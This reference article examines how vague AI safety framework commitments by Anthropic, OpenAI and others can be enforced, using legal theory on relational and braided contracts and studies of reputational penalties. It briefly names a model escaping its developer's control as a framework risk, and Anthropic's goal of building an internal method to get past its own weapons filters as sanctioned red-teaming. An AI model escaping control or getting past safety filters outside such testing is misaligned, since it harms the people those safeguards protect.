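# Informal enforcement of vague AI safety commitments

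## Vague safety commitments and the two ways to enforce them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon, automated attacks on computer networks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers write these documents themselves, and often use words such as "appropriate" or "acceptable" where readers would most want a number. A hedged commitment is a promise whose wording leaves the developer to decide what counts as keeping it. Courts can do little to enforce such a promise, but customers, employees, investors and journalists can still punish a company that they think has gone back on its word. For many of the promises in a safety framework, this may be the only pressure available.

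### What developers publish, and why the law now refers to it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued the first example that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

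Most of the documents have the same structure. The developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. It commits to stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against model theft or filters on the model's output, once a model reaches the threshold. METR found that nine of the twelve documents include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

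Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, among other laws. California's SB 53 is the most direct, requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This creates an adherence duty, which is a legal duty to follow the framework that the developer itself wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation and adds that what constitutes a violation "remains legally unclear".

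One reason to require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, rather than write the rules into law, is that nobody yet knows which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which safeguards will work. Anthropic admits in its framework that it cannot give highly specific detail on either in advance, and a legislature would be unlikely to do better. An adherence duty lets the developer keep the rules up to date and makes them legally binding, but the law can then be no stricter than what the developer has written.

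Whether a company has a legal duty to keep a safety promise also depends on which document contains it. OpenAI (2026) still calls the company's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. But the company has designated a separate document, published in May 2026, as the one that meets its legal obligations. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Companies may therefore have no legal duty to keep some of the industry's best-known promises.

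### A clause with a date and a clause without one

Current safety commitments differ widely in how precise they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, states, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is Anthropic's public account of its models' dangers and the safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal document, states, "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks stemming from our models". It adds that OpenAI tailors these measures, "as appropriate", to reduce the risks to "acceptable levels".

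| Words | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will" | Anthropic has bound itself to the act, with no "may" or "aim to" |
| "publish" | Whether the document is on a public website |
| "a Risk Report" | Whether it has the contents that the policy lists, such as threat models, test results and safeguards |
| "every 3-6 months" | The time between two publication dates |
| OpenAI: "implements" | Whether some safeguard exists, where OpenAI describes it or users run into it |
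| "appropriate", "as appropriate" | Nothing, without OpenAI's own view of what fits the model |
| "safety mitigations" | Very little, since a light measure and a heavy one both qualify |
| "acceptable levels" | Nothing definite, since OpenAI gives no figure for the risk it will accept |

The OpenAI document gives some specifics about what "acceptable" risk means. OpenAI counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a severe harm, and it describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control. It does not say how likely such an incident would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. It weighs the tiers together with "appropriate safety margins", and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining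 risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk, but this strict-sounding commitment depends entirely on the same judgement.

Both companies make some precise commitments and some vague ones. OpenAI commits to publishing a record of any material change to its framework within 30 days, a deadline anyone can check. Anthropic says that if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a very capable model, it will delay development as needed for safety "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself decides whether it still has a lead and how large a lead counts as significant.

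Confirming that a company met a deadline doesn't show how well it met the commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is public, so an outsider can confirm that the company published one. But an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic left out of the public version, beyond the fact of each redaction, which it must disclose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) have the same limitation. In February 2026, the company set a goal of developing, by January 1, 2027, an in-house method for getting past its own chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat everything the participants in its public bug bounty could find. In an update dated October 19, 2026, it reported that it had completed the goal on October 6. The reported date is before the deadline, but whether the method did as well as the bounty participants depends on a comparison that Anthropic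 ran and graded.

Precise commitments can also be awkward for the company that makes them. Anthropic's first policy called for a round of evaluations every three months. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished the latest round three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the delay had improved the tests and that rushing would make them worse. In the same review, Anthropic found that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy specified, because nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

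A company may hedge a commitment because nobody knows the right number, or because it doesn't want to miss a deadline again, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain, but it leaves outsiders little to assess before a risk materialises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post on its strengthened safety reviews, still says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, a statement OpenAI would have kept to even if the group never reviewed any of them.

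### Courts, audiences and what each can see

Two kinds of penalty can follow a broken promise. *Formal enforcement* is a penalty or order from a court or public authority, such as a fine for failing to publish a framework. *Informal enforcement* is a penalty that others impose without a court, such as an engineer turning down a job offer because she no longer believes what the company says about safety.

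The two ways to enforce a commitment require different evidence. Conduct is *observable* when the other party can see it, as when an employee watches colleagues cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. It is *verifiable* when that party can also prove it to a court, as with the date a report went online. The employee may be certain that the shorter test was a bad one, but a judge would have to find that the word "appropriate" required the longer test, and the text gives no standard for deciding that. Precise wording does not solve every problem of evidence. Anthropic's three-day delay clearly broke a precise rule, but the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to report it.

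The distinction appears in how Anthropic polices itself. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can establish that a report reached the board, but people who can read the report have to judge whether the safeguards in it were good enough. Here Anthropic openly relies on informal pressure. It gives the full text of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and notes that staff can object if the public version leaves out too much. When it brings in outside reviewers, it wants both the public and its own staff to give their judgements "significant weight". But a developer that writes its own framework also decides, within limits, who gets to observe it. Until the July 2026 version of the policy, every employee with regular clearance was to receive the full text. Most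 now get a lightly redacted one, a change Anthropic attributed to sensitive material and the company's growth.

An *audience* is a group that can punish a developer informally, and six of them matter here. Customers can switch to a rival. Employees can leave, refuse to join or speak out. Investors can withhold money or ask for better terms. The press can publicize a lapse, which hurts the developer mostly by prompting the other audiences to act. Rival firms can advertise their own better conduct or stop cooperating on common standards. Officials can withdraw goodwill and contracts, or press for stricter law. They can enforce commitments both informally, as with a senator's angry letter, and formally, as with an attorney general's lawsuit.

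Employees may watch the safety work being done, while a customer sees whether the product works and has little reason to know how the developer tested it. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If that is right, it makes more sense to look first at how employees and officials react than at whether sales drop.

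### Whether a promise without a court is worth anything

Some critics hold that a promise is empty if no court can apply it. The watchdog blog ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the April 2025 text generally didn't specify how much assurance its safeguards had to provide, and concluded that the text "isn't much of a commitment". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the widely read AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the rewritten policy of February 2026 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes and readers can therefore rely only on trust in the company.

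The record supports his point that these policies are easy to revise. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A revision doesn't necessarily weaken a policy. One of Anthropic's changes, in April, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with an oversight role in the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's board must approve each change and the company publishes a record of the differences, which makes changes visible but not difficult.

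Competition strengthens the sceptics' case. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company that believes this has a reason to interpret the hedges in its own commitments in its favour whenever a rival is close behind.

The opposing view is that breaking a public promise hurts a company even when no legal penalty follows. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who claimed a fair amount of experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, listed several reasons for companies to keep them. A company that abandons a commitment looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own staff. It may be liable for deceptive advertising if it used its safety practices to sell a product, and for misleading shareholders if its shares trade publicly. Large organisations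 also build teams and procedures around a commitment that are hard to dismantle, and voluntary measures often become the first draft of binding rules.

This list is one person's, gives no figures, and mixes different kinds of items. Liability for advertising or for misleading investors is formal enforcement, and a court would again have to determine exactly what the company had promised. Internal habit doesn't require an audience. Only the charge of hypocrisy is informal enforcement in the strict sense, and its force depends on how much the people making it can withhold. Even Mowshowitz grants that companies face consequences for walking back a promise, including when they never made it a hard commitment and had a strong reason to drop it, though he wrote that the severity "depends on the circumstances".

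The two camps are closer than they sound, because the penalties on that list apply most easily when a company publicly abandons a promise. A newspaper can then print the old sentence beside the new one. A company that reads "appropriate" loosely can settle for a weaker safeguard, call it appropriate, and leave the published sentence unchanged. Somebody would have to find out what the company did, judge that it fell short of words that set no standard, and persuade others to act. Acting often means giving something up, such as a product for a customer who leaves or a salary for an employee who resigns. Believers in informal pressure have to show that this happens. The AI disputes of 2026 are the first real chance to check whether anyone outside a company penalizes it for reading a hedged commitment loosely.

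## Braided contracts between firms: the original cases and the theory

Companies relied on promises that no court would enforce long before AI developers made any. A *relational contract* is an understanding that the parties keep because they value their future dealings with each other. *Braiding* adds a few enforceable duties to share information. Each company uses what it learns to judge, and if necessary punish, conduct that no contract could specify. Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott, professors at Columbia Law School, developed the theory from joint projects between companies in fast-changing industries. In these projects, as with an AI safety framework, nobody can say at the start what good performance will look like.

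### Promises that depend on future business

In 1963, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published a study of forty-three businesses in Wisconsin. As Hadfield and Bozovic recount in *Scaffolding* (2016), he found that the businesses often failed to plan for problems and seldom used the law to resolve them. Their contracts were mostly standard forms that they filed away. When a problem came up, the two sides worked out a solution "as if there had never been any original contract". Macaulay thought they behaved this way because they had little room for honest disagreement. They traded standard goods, experienced people wrote the specifications, and everyone knew the customs of the industry.

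Economists' main explanation for what kept such companies honest without the threat of a lawsuit was the profit from future orders. In a 2002 article, George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy applied the same reasoning within companies, arguing that even formal-looking processes such as pay and internal auditing often depend on informal agreements.

Jonathan Levin and other economists express the idea as an inequality. Suppose a supplier earns v in each period from a customer, over and above what it could earn elsewhere, and the customer will leave for good if the supplier breaks a promise. The supplier gives the next period a weight of d, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. Breaking the promise costs it d × v in the next period, d² × v in the one after that, and so on without end. The losses add up to v × d/(1 − d), so the supplier keeps its promise only if the gain from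 breaking it, G, is no larger than that:

G ≤ v × d/(1 − d)

At d = 0.9, the multiplier d/(1 − d) is 9, so a relationship worth $10 million a period outweighs any temptation up to $90 million. At d = 0.5, the multiplier is 1, and the same relationship outweighs temptations only up to $10 million. A low d can reflect impatience, or a real chance that the relationship will end soon for other reasons. An AI developer that expects the next year or two to decide who leads the market has a low d, so the risk of losing customers' trust in five years will do little to restrain it.

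A company's decision-makers may also be less patient than the company. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010), in *Braiding*, point out that an employee whose annual bonus doesn't depend on later years may cheat a business partner even when this will hurt the company. A manager with a launch target could break a safety promise for the same reason.

People also keep promises for reasons other than future profit. Experiments that Gilson and colleagues review suggest that 40 to 60 percent of subjects reward fair treatment and punish selfishness even when they gain nothing from it. Small communities can shut out a member who cheats, which harms that person's social life as well as their business. These motives reinforce one another. In one experiment, shirking fell from 65 percent to 21 percent once the other side had another chance to respond. However, people can punish bad conduct only if they can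 see and understand it.

### When neither a judge nor a partner can tell

Unlike a private partner, a court can compel people to hand over evidence, but it still needs something to measure that evidence against. A precise rule is easy for a judge to apply, but it may suit the circumstances badly by the time it applies, and whichever side it happens to favour can then demand better terms. Under a vague standard, the judge has the benefit of hindsight but must choose a proxy, meaning a measurable fact that stands in for the conduct in question. Gilson and colleagues add that a party bound by a vague standard will be tempted to adopt whichever reading burdens it least.

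When companies enforce a deal informally in unfamiliar work, one may mistake an honest failure for cheating and retaliate, and the other may retaliate in turn. A company can break this cycle by forgiving some apparent offences, which game theorists find is beneficial when mistakes are moderately common. But if the companies are strangers doing something entirely new, they may be unable to interpret each other's actions at all, and the retaliation can escalate until the relationship ends.

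Both problems apply to AI safety. A judge has no standard for the word "appropriate", and a customer or journalist who learns that a developer chose a weak safeguard can't easily tell whether the developer acted in bad faith or made an honest judgement about a model that nobody fully understands.

### The original braided contracts

*Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott 2009) uses three contracts as examples. Under a 2001 agreement, the tractor maker Deere would buy fuel filtration systems, injection nozzles and related products from Stanadyne for five years. In 1996, Apple arranged for SCI Systems to make some Apple products at a plant in Fountain, Colorado. In 1999, Warner-Lambert and Ligand Pharmaceuticals agreed to collaborate on drug research and development. Contracts of this kind bind the companies to share revealing information, but not necessarily to buy or sell anything.

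The fullest example is a fourth contract, from November 1997, between Pharmacopeia, a small drug-discovery company, and the much larger Bristol-Myers Squibb. The firms agreed to search libraries of chemical compounds for potential drugs. The research would last three years, with up to two more if both agreed.

| Stage | What the contract fixed | What it left to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Quarterly reports, disclosure of all inventions, open laboratories and open data | Which compounds to pursue, and how much effort was "reasonable" |
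| Decisions | A committee with three members from each company, quarterly meetings and unanimous votes | What the committee decided |
| Disagreement | Referral to senior vice presidents and, at the top, the two chief executives | How to settle the dispute |
| Withdrawal | Bristol-Myers Squibb's right to stop funding if the chief executives could not agree, for a fee | Whether the research was worth continuing |
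| Sale of a drug | Licences, royalties and development milestones | The price of a licence back to Pharmacopeia if its partner gave up |

Under the information duties, scientists from each company could visit the other's laboratory and inspect its data, so they would learn how capable their partners were and whether those partners shared results honestly. Because the committee had to be unanimous, one sceptic could insist on more evidence. But a member who held out only from stubbornness would have to explain the dispute to a boss who wanted it settled quickly.

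What each company learned about the other would be of little use with a different partner, so the longer they worked together, the more each would lose by switching. Gilson and colleagues argue that these *switching costs* deter cheating where neither a detailed contract nor the hope of future orders could. A company that hid its results would risk losing a partner it could not quickly replace. In terms of the inequality, the shared information made cheating easier to notice and raised v, the value of staying.

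If the contract had not specified who would sell a new drug, each company would have had more reason to hide its work as the research got closer to producing one. The contract therefore gave Bristol-Myers Squibb the first right to develop the compounds, in return for royalties. If Bristol-Myers Squibb didn't pursue them diligently, Pharmacopeia could end the licences and seek rights to its partner's technology. These terms would apply once the companies knew what they had found, so they could be written and enforced like those of an ordinary contract.

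The authors chose this one contract because it contains all the essential features, and they don't claim that it is typical. They call their account of why the companies designed it this way a "just-so story", since the design probably emerged gradually in practice.

A safety framework contains only part of this arrangement. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months looks much like Pharmacopeia's duty to report every quarter. But the public has no seat on a committee, can't visit the laboratory, and can't delay a decision until it gets more evidence. Switching costs may also favour the developer. Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb came to depend on each other, whereas a business that has built its products on one developer's model may be unable to make a credible threat to leave.

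### What courts should enforce

Gilson and colleagues want courts to protect only the exchange of information. Under what they call *low-powered* enforcement, a court punishes a company for blatantly refusing to collaborate or for misusing what it learned, but not for investing too little or producing a disappointing result. *High-powered* enforcement bases the usual damages on the outcome.

Their main example is a dispute between Eli Lilly and Emisphere Technologies. The companies agreed in 1997 to develop "carrier" chemicals that would let patients swallow protein drugs without digesting them. Emisphere complained that in 2000 Lilly began secret projects using the same carriers with other proteins, and that staff on the joint programme passed Emisphere's confidential information to the secret team. In 2006, a federal court in Indiana found that Lilly had broken the contract and forfeited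 its investment in the project.

According to Gilson and colleagues, the court had three options. It could have told Emisphere to sue for patent infringement, which would probably have left Emisphere with no remedy. It could have treated Lilly as having promised a working drug carrier and awarded damages for not delivering one. It chose the third option, which was to enforce only the limits on using shared information. "Low-powered" therefore describes the duty that a court enforces, and the consequences of breaching that duty can still be severe, as they were for Lilly.

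Regulators can take the same approach. In 1998, three of Intel's largest customers, Digital, Intergraph and Compaq, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. They said Intel had cut them off from advance technical details of its processors in order to win disputes over patents and technology. Under the 1999 settlement, Intel could no longer use access to this information as leverage in such disputes. It could still withhold it for other lawful business reasons, and it did not have to work with anyone it didn't want to.

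The authors have two reasons for this restraint. Companies exploring an uncertain project should be free to drop it when it looks bad, and awarding damages for dropping it would discourage them from exploring at all. At the start, though, strangers have no grounds for trust, so they need some legal protection against theft and deceit while they get to know each other. In a later article, *Contract and Innovation* (2013), they argue that sophisticated companies understand their own dealings better than a generalist judge does, and that courts should respect the companies' arrangements.

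This reasoning suggests that a court should penalize an AI developer for withholding or falsifying a report it had promised, but leave audiences to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The reasoning applies less well to the safeguards themselves, because their failure may harm people who never agreed to the risk, whereas the loss from a failed drug project falls mainly on the two companies that chose to take it. Gilson and colleagues limit their argument to sophisticated commercial parties and treat consumer protection as a separate question, and most of those who rely on a safety framework are closer to consumers.

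### Crowding out and crowding in

*Crowding out* occurs when formal enforcement weakens informal enforcement. In the best-known example, an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late. Parents had previously felt obliged to be on time, but now they treated the fine as a price for extra care.

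Laboratory experiments have produced similar results. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that when a deal depended only on trust, many subjects paid more and worked harder than self-interest required. When a third party could fine anyone who broke the deal, average pay and effort both fell and trust almost disappeared. Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck found that the effect depended on the strength of enforcement, and that intermediate levels reduced honesty.

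Gilson and colleagues think heavy penalties have this effect because they hide what people are like. A company that pays its debts under threat of ruin doesn't show whether it would pay them without the threat. Heavy penalties also discourage frankness. Under American contract law, if a company asks to change the terms, its partner may treat the request as a breach, and the company can then lose everything it had earned under the deal, so it may decide to say nothing. Something similar could happen with safety frameworks. Anthropic might have been less open about its three-day delay in 2024 if every admission brought a large fine.

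The reverse effect, *crowding in*, occurs when formal enforcement strengthens informal enforcement. Experimenters have found less evidence of it, though Sergio Lazzarini, Gary Miller and Todd Zenger reported that cheap contracts helped people cooperate when they were unlikely to deal with each other again. Scott Baker and Albert Choi's *Crowding In* offers a theoretical explanation. It models two parties in a long relationship who can punish each other by suing or by withdrawing their business. A lawsuit costs money, and withdrawing business can prevent trades that would have benefited both parties.

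In their model, the two penalties are partly substitutes, so the more the parties use one, the less they need the other. But when a judge decides whether a company used its "best efforts", others also learn something about how the company behaved, and they can adjust their own penalties accordingly. Baker and Choi conclude that the best arrangement will often combine low legal penalties, which keep down the cost of litigation, with reputational penalties that make up the difference.

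Under both theories, legal penalties should be light, but the theories differ on whether a court should interpret a vague promise. Gilson and colleagues would rather judges not assess the quality of performance, while Baker and Choi see a benefit in learning what judges conclude about it. Baker and Choi's argument looks stronger for AI safety, where the audience initially knows much less than a business partner would. A trial that made a developer's internal test results public could matter more than the resulting fine. That benefit depends on the ruling being reasonably accurate, which is hard to ensure when the standard is as vague as "acceptable".

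### Why companies choose vague terms

A vague contract term can be a sensible way to save money. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, compare the cost of drafting a contract with the cost of enforcing it. Two companies that specify a widget weighing ten pounds must work out in advance that weight is what matters. If they ask for a widget of "merchantable quality" instead, they save that effort but leave a court to decide what "merchantable" means if they have a dispute. They may never need to pay for that decision, because most promises cause no dispute and companies settle many of the disputes that do arise. A court may also know more by then than the companies did when they signed.

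Courts sometimes apply even very vague terms. In 2018, a Delaware judge used a "material adverse change" clause to release the German company Fresenius from a $4.75 billion agreement to buy the drug maker Akorn, as Hwang recounts in *Collaborative Intent* (2022). It was the first time Delaware's courts had found such a change. Lawyers had negotiated these clauses at length for years with almost no guidance on what would trigger one.

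Hwang doubts that companies always choose vague wording deliberately. She interviewed two dozen in-house dealmakers in industries including technology, hospitality and gaming. They described bargaining at length with their own colleagues before meeting the other side, because several departments with different goals had to approve each deal. A vague phrase could simply be the wording that every department would accept. An AI developer's safety, product, policy and legal staff could settle on "appropriate" in the same way, without anyone intending to mislead the public.

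In a business contract, however, each side has a lawyer, which is one reason Scott and Triantis expect companies to reach a sensible mixture of precise and vague terms. A developer writes its safety framework alone, with no lawyer for the public asking for a number, and only the developer enjoys the flexibility of vague wording. The efficiency argument explains why some vagueness is unavoidable, but it gives no reason to think that developers have chosen the right amount.

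### How well the theory fits what companies do

*The Private Order of Innovation Networks* (Jennejohn 2015) challenges the theory of braiding most directly. Jennejohn examined a broad range of agreements between companies that develop technology together, and found that many had no braiding mechanisms in situations where the theory predicts them. He argues that collaborators face many problems, whereas Gilson and colleagues treat the risk that one side will exploit the other as the only one. In his view, companies combine different contract terms because they face different mixtures of problems.

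Jennejohn also disputes Gilson and colleagues' account of the courts. He finds that judges in these disputes use several legal doctrines at once to deal with whatever has gone wrong, rather than just lightly protecting an informal relationship. If he is right, the Lilly case is a weaker guide to what courts will do than Gilson and colleagues suggest.

Jennejohn later found better support for braiding in American defence contracts. *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020) describes "alpha contracting", which the Department of Defense introduced in the late twentieth century to buy advanced weapons. Officials and a chosen supplier write the specifications together, under joint committees that pass disputes up to senior managers. The supplier has often worked with the government for years and hopes to do so again, so the threat of losing future orders should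 already be strong. The two sides still build a formal structure, which increases trust according to the department's own studies. This evidence comes from one unusual market, but it supports the claim that formal duties can help informal ones.

Interviews by Hadfield and Bozovic point to another use for a written contract. They asked thirty businesses in California how they managed an important outside relationship. Forty percent, all small, said they had no relationships that mattered for innovation. Much like the businesses Macaulay studied, they made little use of contracts and relied on reputation and the threat of taking their business elsewhere. The other sixty percent, ranging from small businesses to Fortune 1000 companies, described relationships that did matter for innovation. They didn't expect to sue either, but they wrote detailed contracts, took legal advice and consulted the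 contracts often. One electronics executive said that neither side had "any intent to use this contract" in court, but also said, "I cite contracts all the time".

Hadfield and Bozovic argue that these companies used the contract to agree on what counted as a breach. Macaulay's manufacturers could rely on the customs of their trade, but people inventing something new have none to rely on. Two companies that read the same document with help from lawyers trained in the same reasoning are more likely to agree on whether something is a breach. A company that knows others will call its conduct a breach has more reason to avoid it. Hadfield and Bozovic call this use of contracts *scaffolding*. Unlike braiding, it doesn't require a court to enforce anything. Their sample is small, and they call their evidence preliminary because it consists of what businesses said about themselves.

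Scaffolding may be the closest parallel to a safety framework, because it explains how a document can matter even if nobody sues over it. Employees, customers and journalists can each tell whether a company met a published deadline without consulting each other. They have no common standard for judging what is "appropriate", and no shared body of legal reasoning to supply one, so someone else, such as a watchdog group or an outside reviewer, would have to persuade them to adopt the same view.

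### When a hedged promise holds

The repeated-game condition assumes one partner who notices every breach. A developer's promise to the public has many audiences, and they may not find out, or may disagree about what they have found. The following one-shot version is this reference's own simplification. A developer keeps its promise if

G ≤ pqR + psF

Here G is what the developer gains by breaking the promise, and p is the chance that outsiders discover what it did. If they do, q is the chance that audiences agree it was a breach, and s is the chance that a court agrees. R is the *reputational penalty*, meaning what the developer loses when audiences change how they treat it, and F is the fine. R corresponds to v × d/(1 − d) in the single-customer case, added up across every audience.

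Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, but would lose $400 million if its audiences turned against it. All the values in the table are invented.

| | p | q | pqR | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 | $60 million | Yes |
| Audiences agree less often | 0.5 | 0.2 | $40 million | No |
| Discovery becomes more likely | 0.8 | 0.2 | $64 million | Yes |

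Even when the potential penalty is eight times the gain, a small fall in q is enough to make the promise fail. With p at 0.5, it fails when q drops below 0.25. A developer can lower q itself by choosing vaguer words. Better disclosure can offset this, since raising p to 0.8 makes the promise hold for any q above about 0.16.

A $1 million fine would add only $0.5 million to the expected cost when p is 0.5, even if a court were certain to impose it after discovery. The court case could matter far more, for the reason Baker and Choi give. If the prospect of a public ruling raised q from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected penalty would rise by $20 million, 40 times what the fine adds.

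The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats audiences as if they reached a single verdict, although employees may be outraged by something that customers ignore. It also assumes that the developer calculates its chances correctly and cares only about money. Nobody can read p or q off a real case, and while researchers have estimated reputational penalties for other kinds of corporate misconduct, R for a broken AI safety promise is unknown. The formula is still useful for working out what to look for when a developer appears to have broken a hedged commitment:

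1. Who found out, and did they learn it from the developer, from an insider or from their own investigation? This concerns p.
2. Did the audiences agree that it was a breach? This concerns q, and it is where hedged wording should do the most damage.
3. What could those audiences impose, and did they impose it? This concerns R, along with any fine.
4. Did the developer change its conduct? A company can suffer bad publicity and carry on as before, so criticism alone doesn't show that the pressure worked.

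## Earlier evidence: corporate misconduct, chemical safety and online privacy

Economists have estimated reputational penalties from share prices since the early 1980s. When news of misconduct breaks, they measure how far the company's shares fall relative to the rest of the market, then subtract its fines and settlements. The remainder is their estimate of the reputational penalty that investors expect. It can be several times the legal penalty or close to zero, depending in large part on whether the misconduct harmed people who do business with the company.

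### When a company cheats its investors or customers

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases of financial misreporting that US federal authorities brought against companies between 1978 and 2002. When a company is found to have exaggerated its assets, its share price will fall even if nobody trusts it any less. They therefore estimated how much of each fall only corrected the inflated price, by multiplying the assets the company later wrote off by its industry's typical ratio of market value to book value. They then subtracted this amount and the legal penalties from the total fall in the company's market value.

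For the 384 companies with enough data, the total loss in share value was $152.5 billion. Fines accounted for $5.0 billion of this, settlements of shareholder lawsuits for $8.6 billion, and the price correction for $37.4 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, about 7.5 times the fines and settlements combined, is the estimated loss of reputation. This loss was larger for companies that depended more on promises that customers and suppliers have to take on trust, as the theory of relational contracts predicts.

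Investors reacted before any official finding. Shares fell by an average of 25 percent on the day of the first bad news, which in more than half of cases was the company's own admission of an accounting irregularity. They fell by a further 9.6 percent, on average, when a regulator first disclosed its case. Audiences evidently don't need to wait for a court, but accounting rules are detailed, and a company that restates its profits admits that its earlier figures were wrong. A developer doesn't admit any error by disclosing how it interpreted the word "appropriate" in a safety commitment.

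This method counts any loss that the researchers couldn't attribute to something else as reputational, including the cost of new financial controls and the time managers spend on the investigation. The sample also contains only companies that got caught, so the estimates are evidence about R, the penalty after discovery, but give no reliable figure for p, the chance of discovery.

News of American cases often comes out in stages over several years, so it is hard to know which share price movements to count. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoided this problem by using British cases. During the period studied, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Of 341 announcements between January 2001 and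 January 2011, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. The study excluded those with leaks, unspecified compensation or other complicating news, which left 40.

The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68 percent from the day before the announcement to the day after. Fines averaged 0.15 percent of a company's value and compensation 0.12 percent, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41 percent. Armour and colleagues describe this loss as nearly nine times the fines. It is about five times the fines and compensation combined.

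Companies that paid more did not suffer larger reputational losses. An announcement could therefore damage a company's reputation even when the fine was small, presumably because it gave customers and investors new information, as Baker and Choi argue court rulings do.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

Armour and colleagues then divided their cases by victim. In 26, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or running misleading advertisements. In the other 14, it had wronged outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering or by manipulating a market. The reputational loss in the first group averaged 2.31 percent of the company's value. In the second group, fines were larger on average, but share prices rose slightly, by an amount indistinguishable from zero.

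Customers who learn that a bank sold unsuitable mortgages have a reason to go elsewhere, but they have no particular reason to expect worse service from a bank that failed to stop a criminal from laundering money. Fourteen cases are too few to establish this on their own, but studies of pollution, which also mostly harms outsiders, also suggest it.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost market value, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. They concluded that it is mainly the law, rather than reputation, that disciplines polluters. The following details come from a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. The researchers collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured share returns over two days around the first press report, and found fines or damages for 148 of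 them. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the first report was of an allegation. Across the cases with penalty data, however, the average fall was 0.62 percent, while legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value.

Dividing the studies' own totals and averages gives the ratios below. The legal penalty includes compensation and settlements as well as fines.

| Misconduct | Cases | Market loss as a multiple of the legal penalty | Reputational loss as a multiple of the legal penalty |
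|---|---|---|---|
| Financial misreporting, US | 384 | About 11 | About 7.5 |
| Wrongs against customers or investors, UK | 26 | About 8.5 | About 7.5 |
| Wrongs against outsiders, UK | 14 | No significant loss | No significant loss |
| Environmental violations, US | 478 | About 1 or less | Not distinguishable from zero |

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and then repeated the analysis on newer data. They found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Larger reputational penalties might have been expected in the newer data, since the original sample ends before social media and before many investors took an interest in sustainability. Fines had risen in dollar terms but had shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

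Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties when a company harms outsiders, because its customers and investors won't penalize the company themselves.

### Which kind of harm AI safety promises concern

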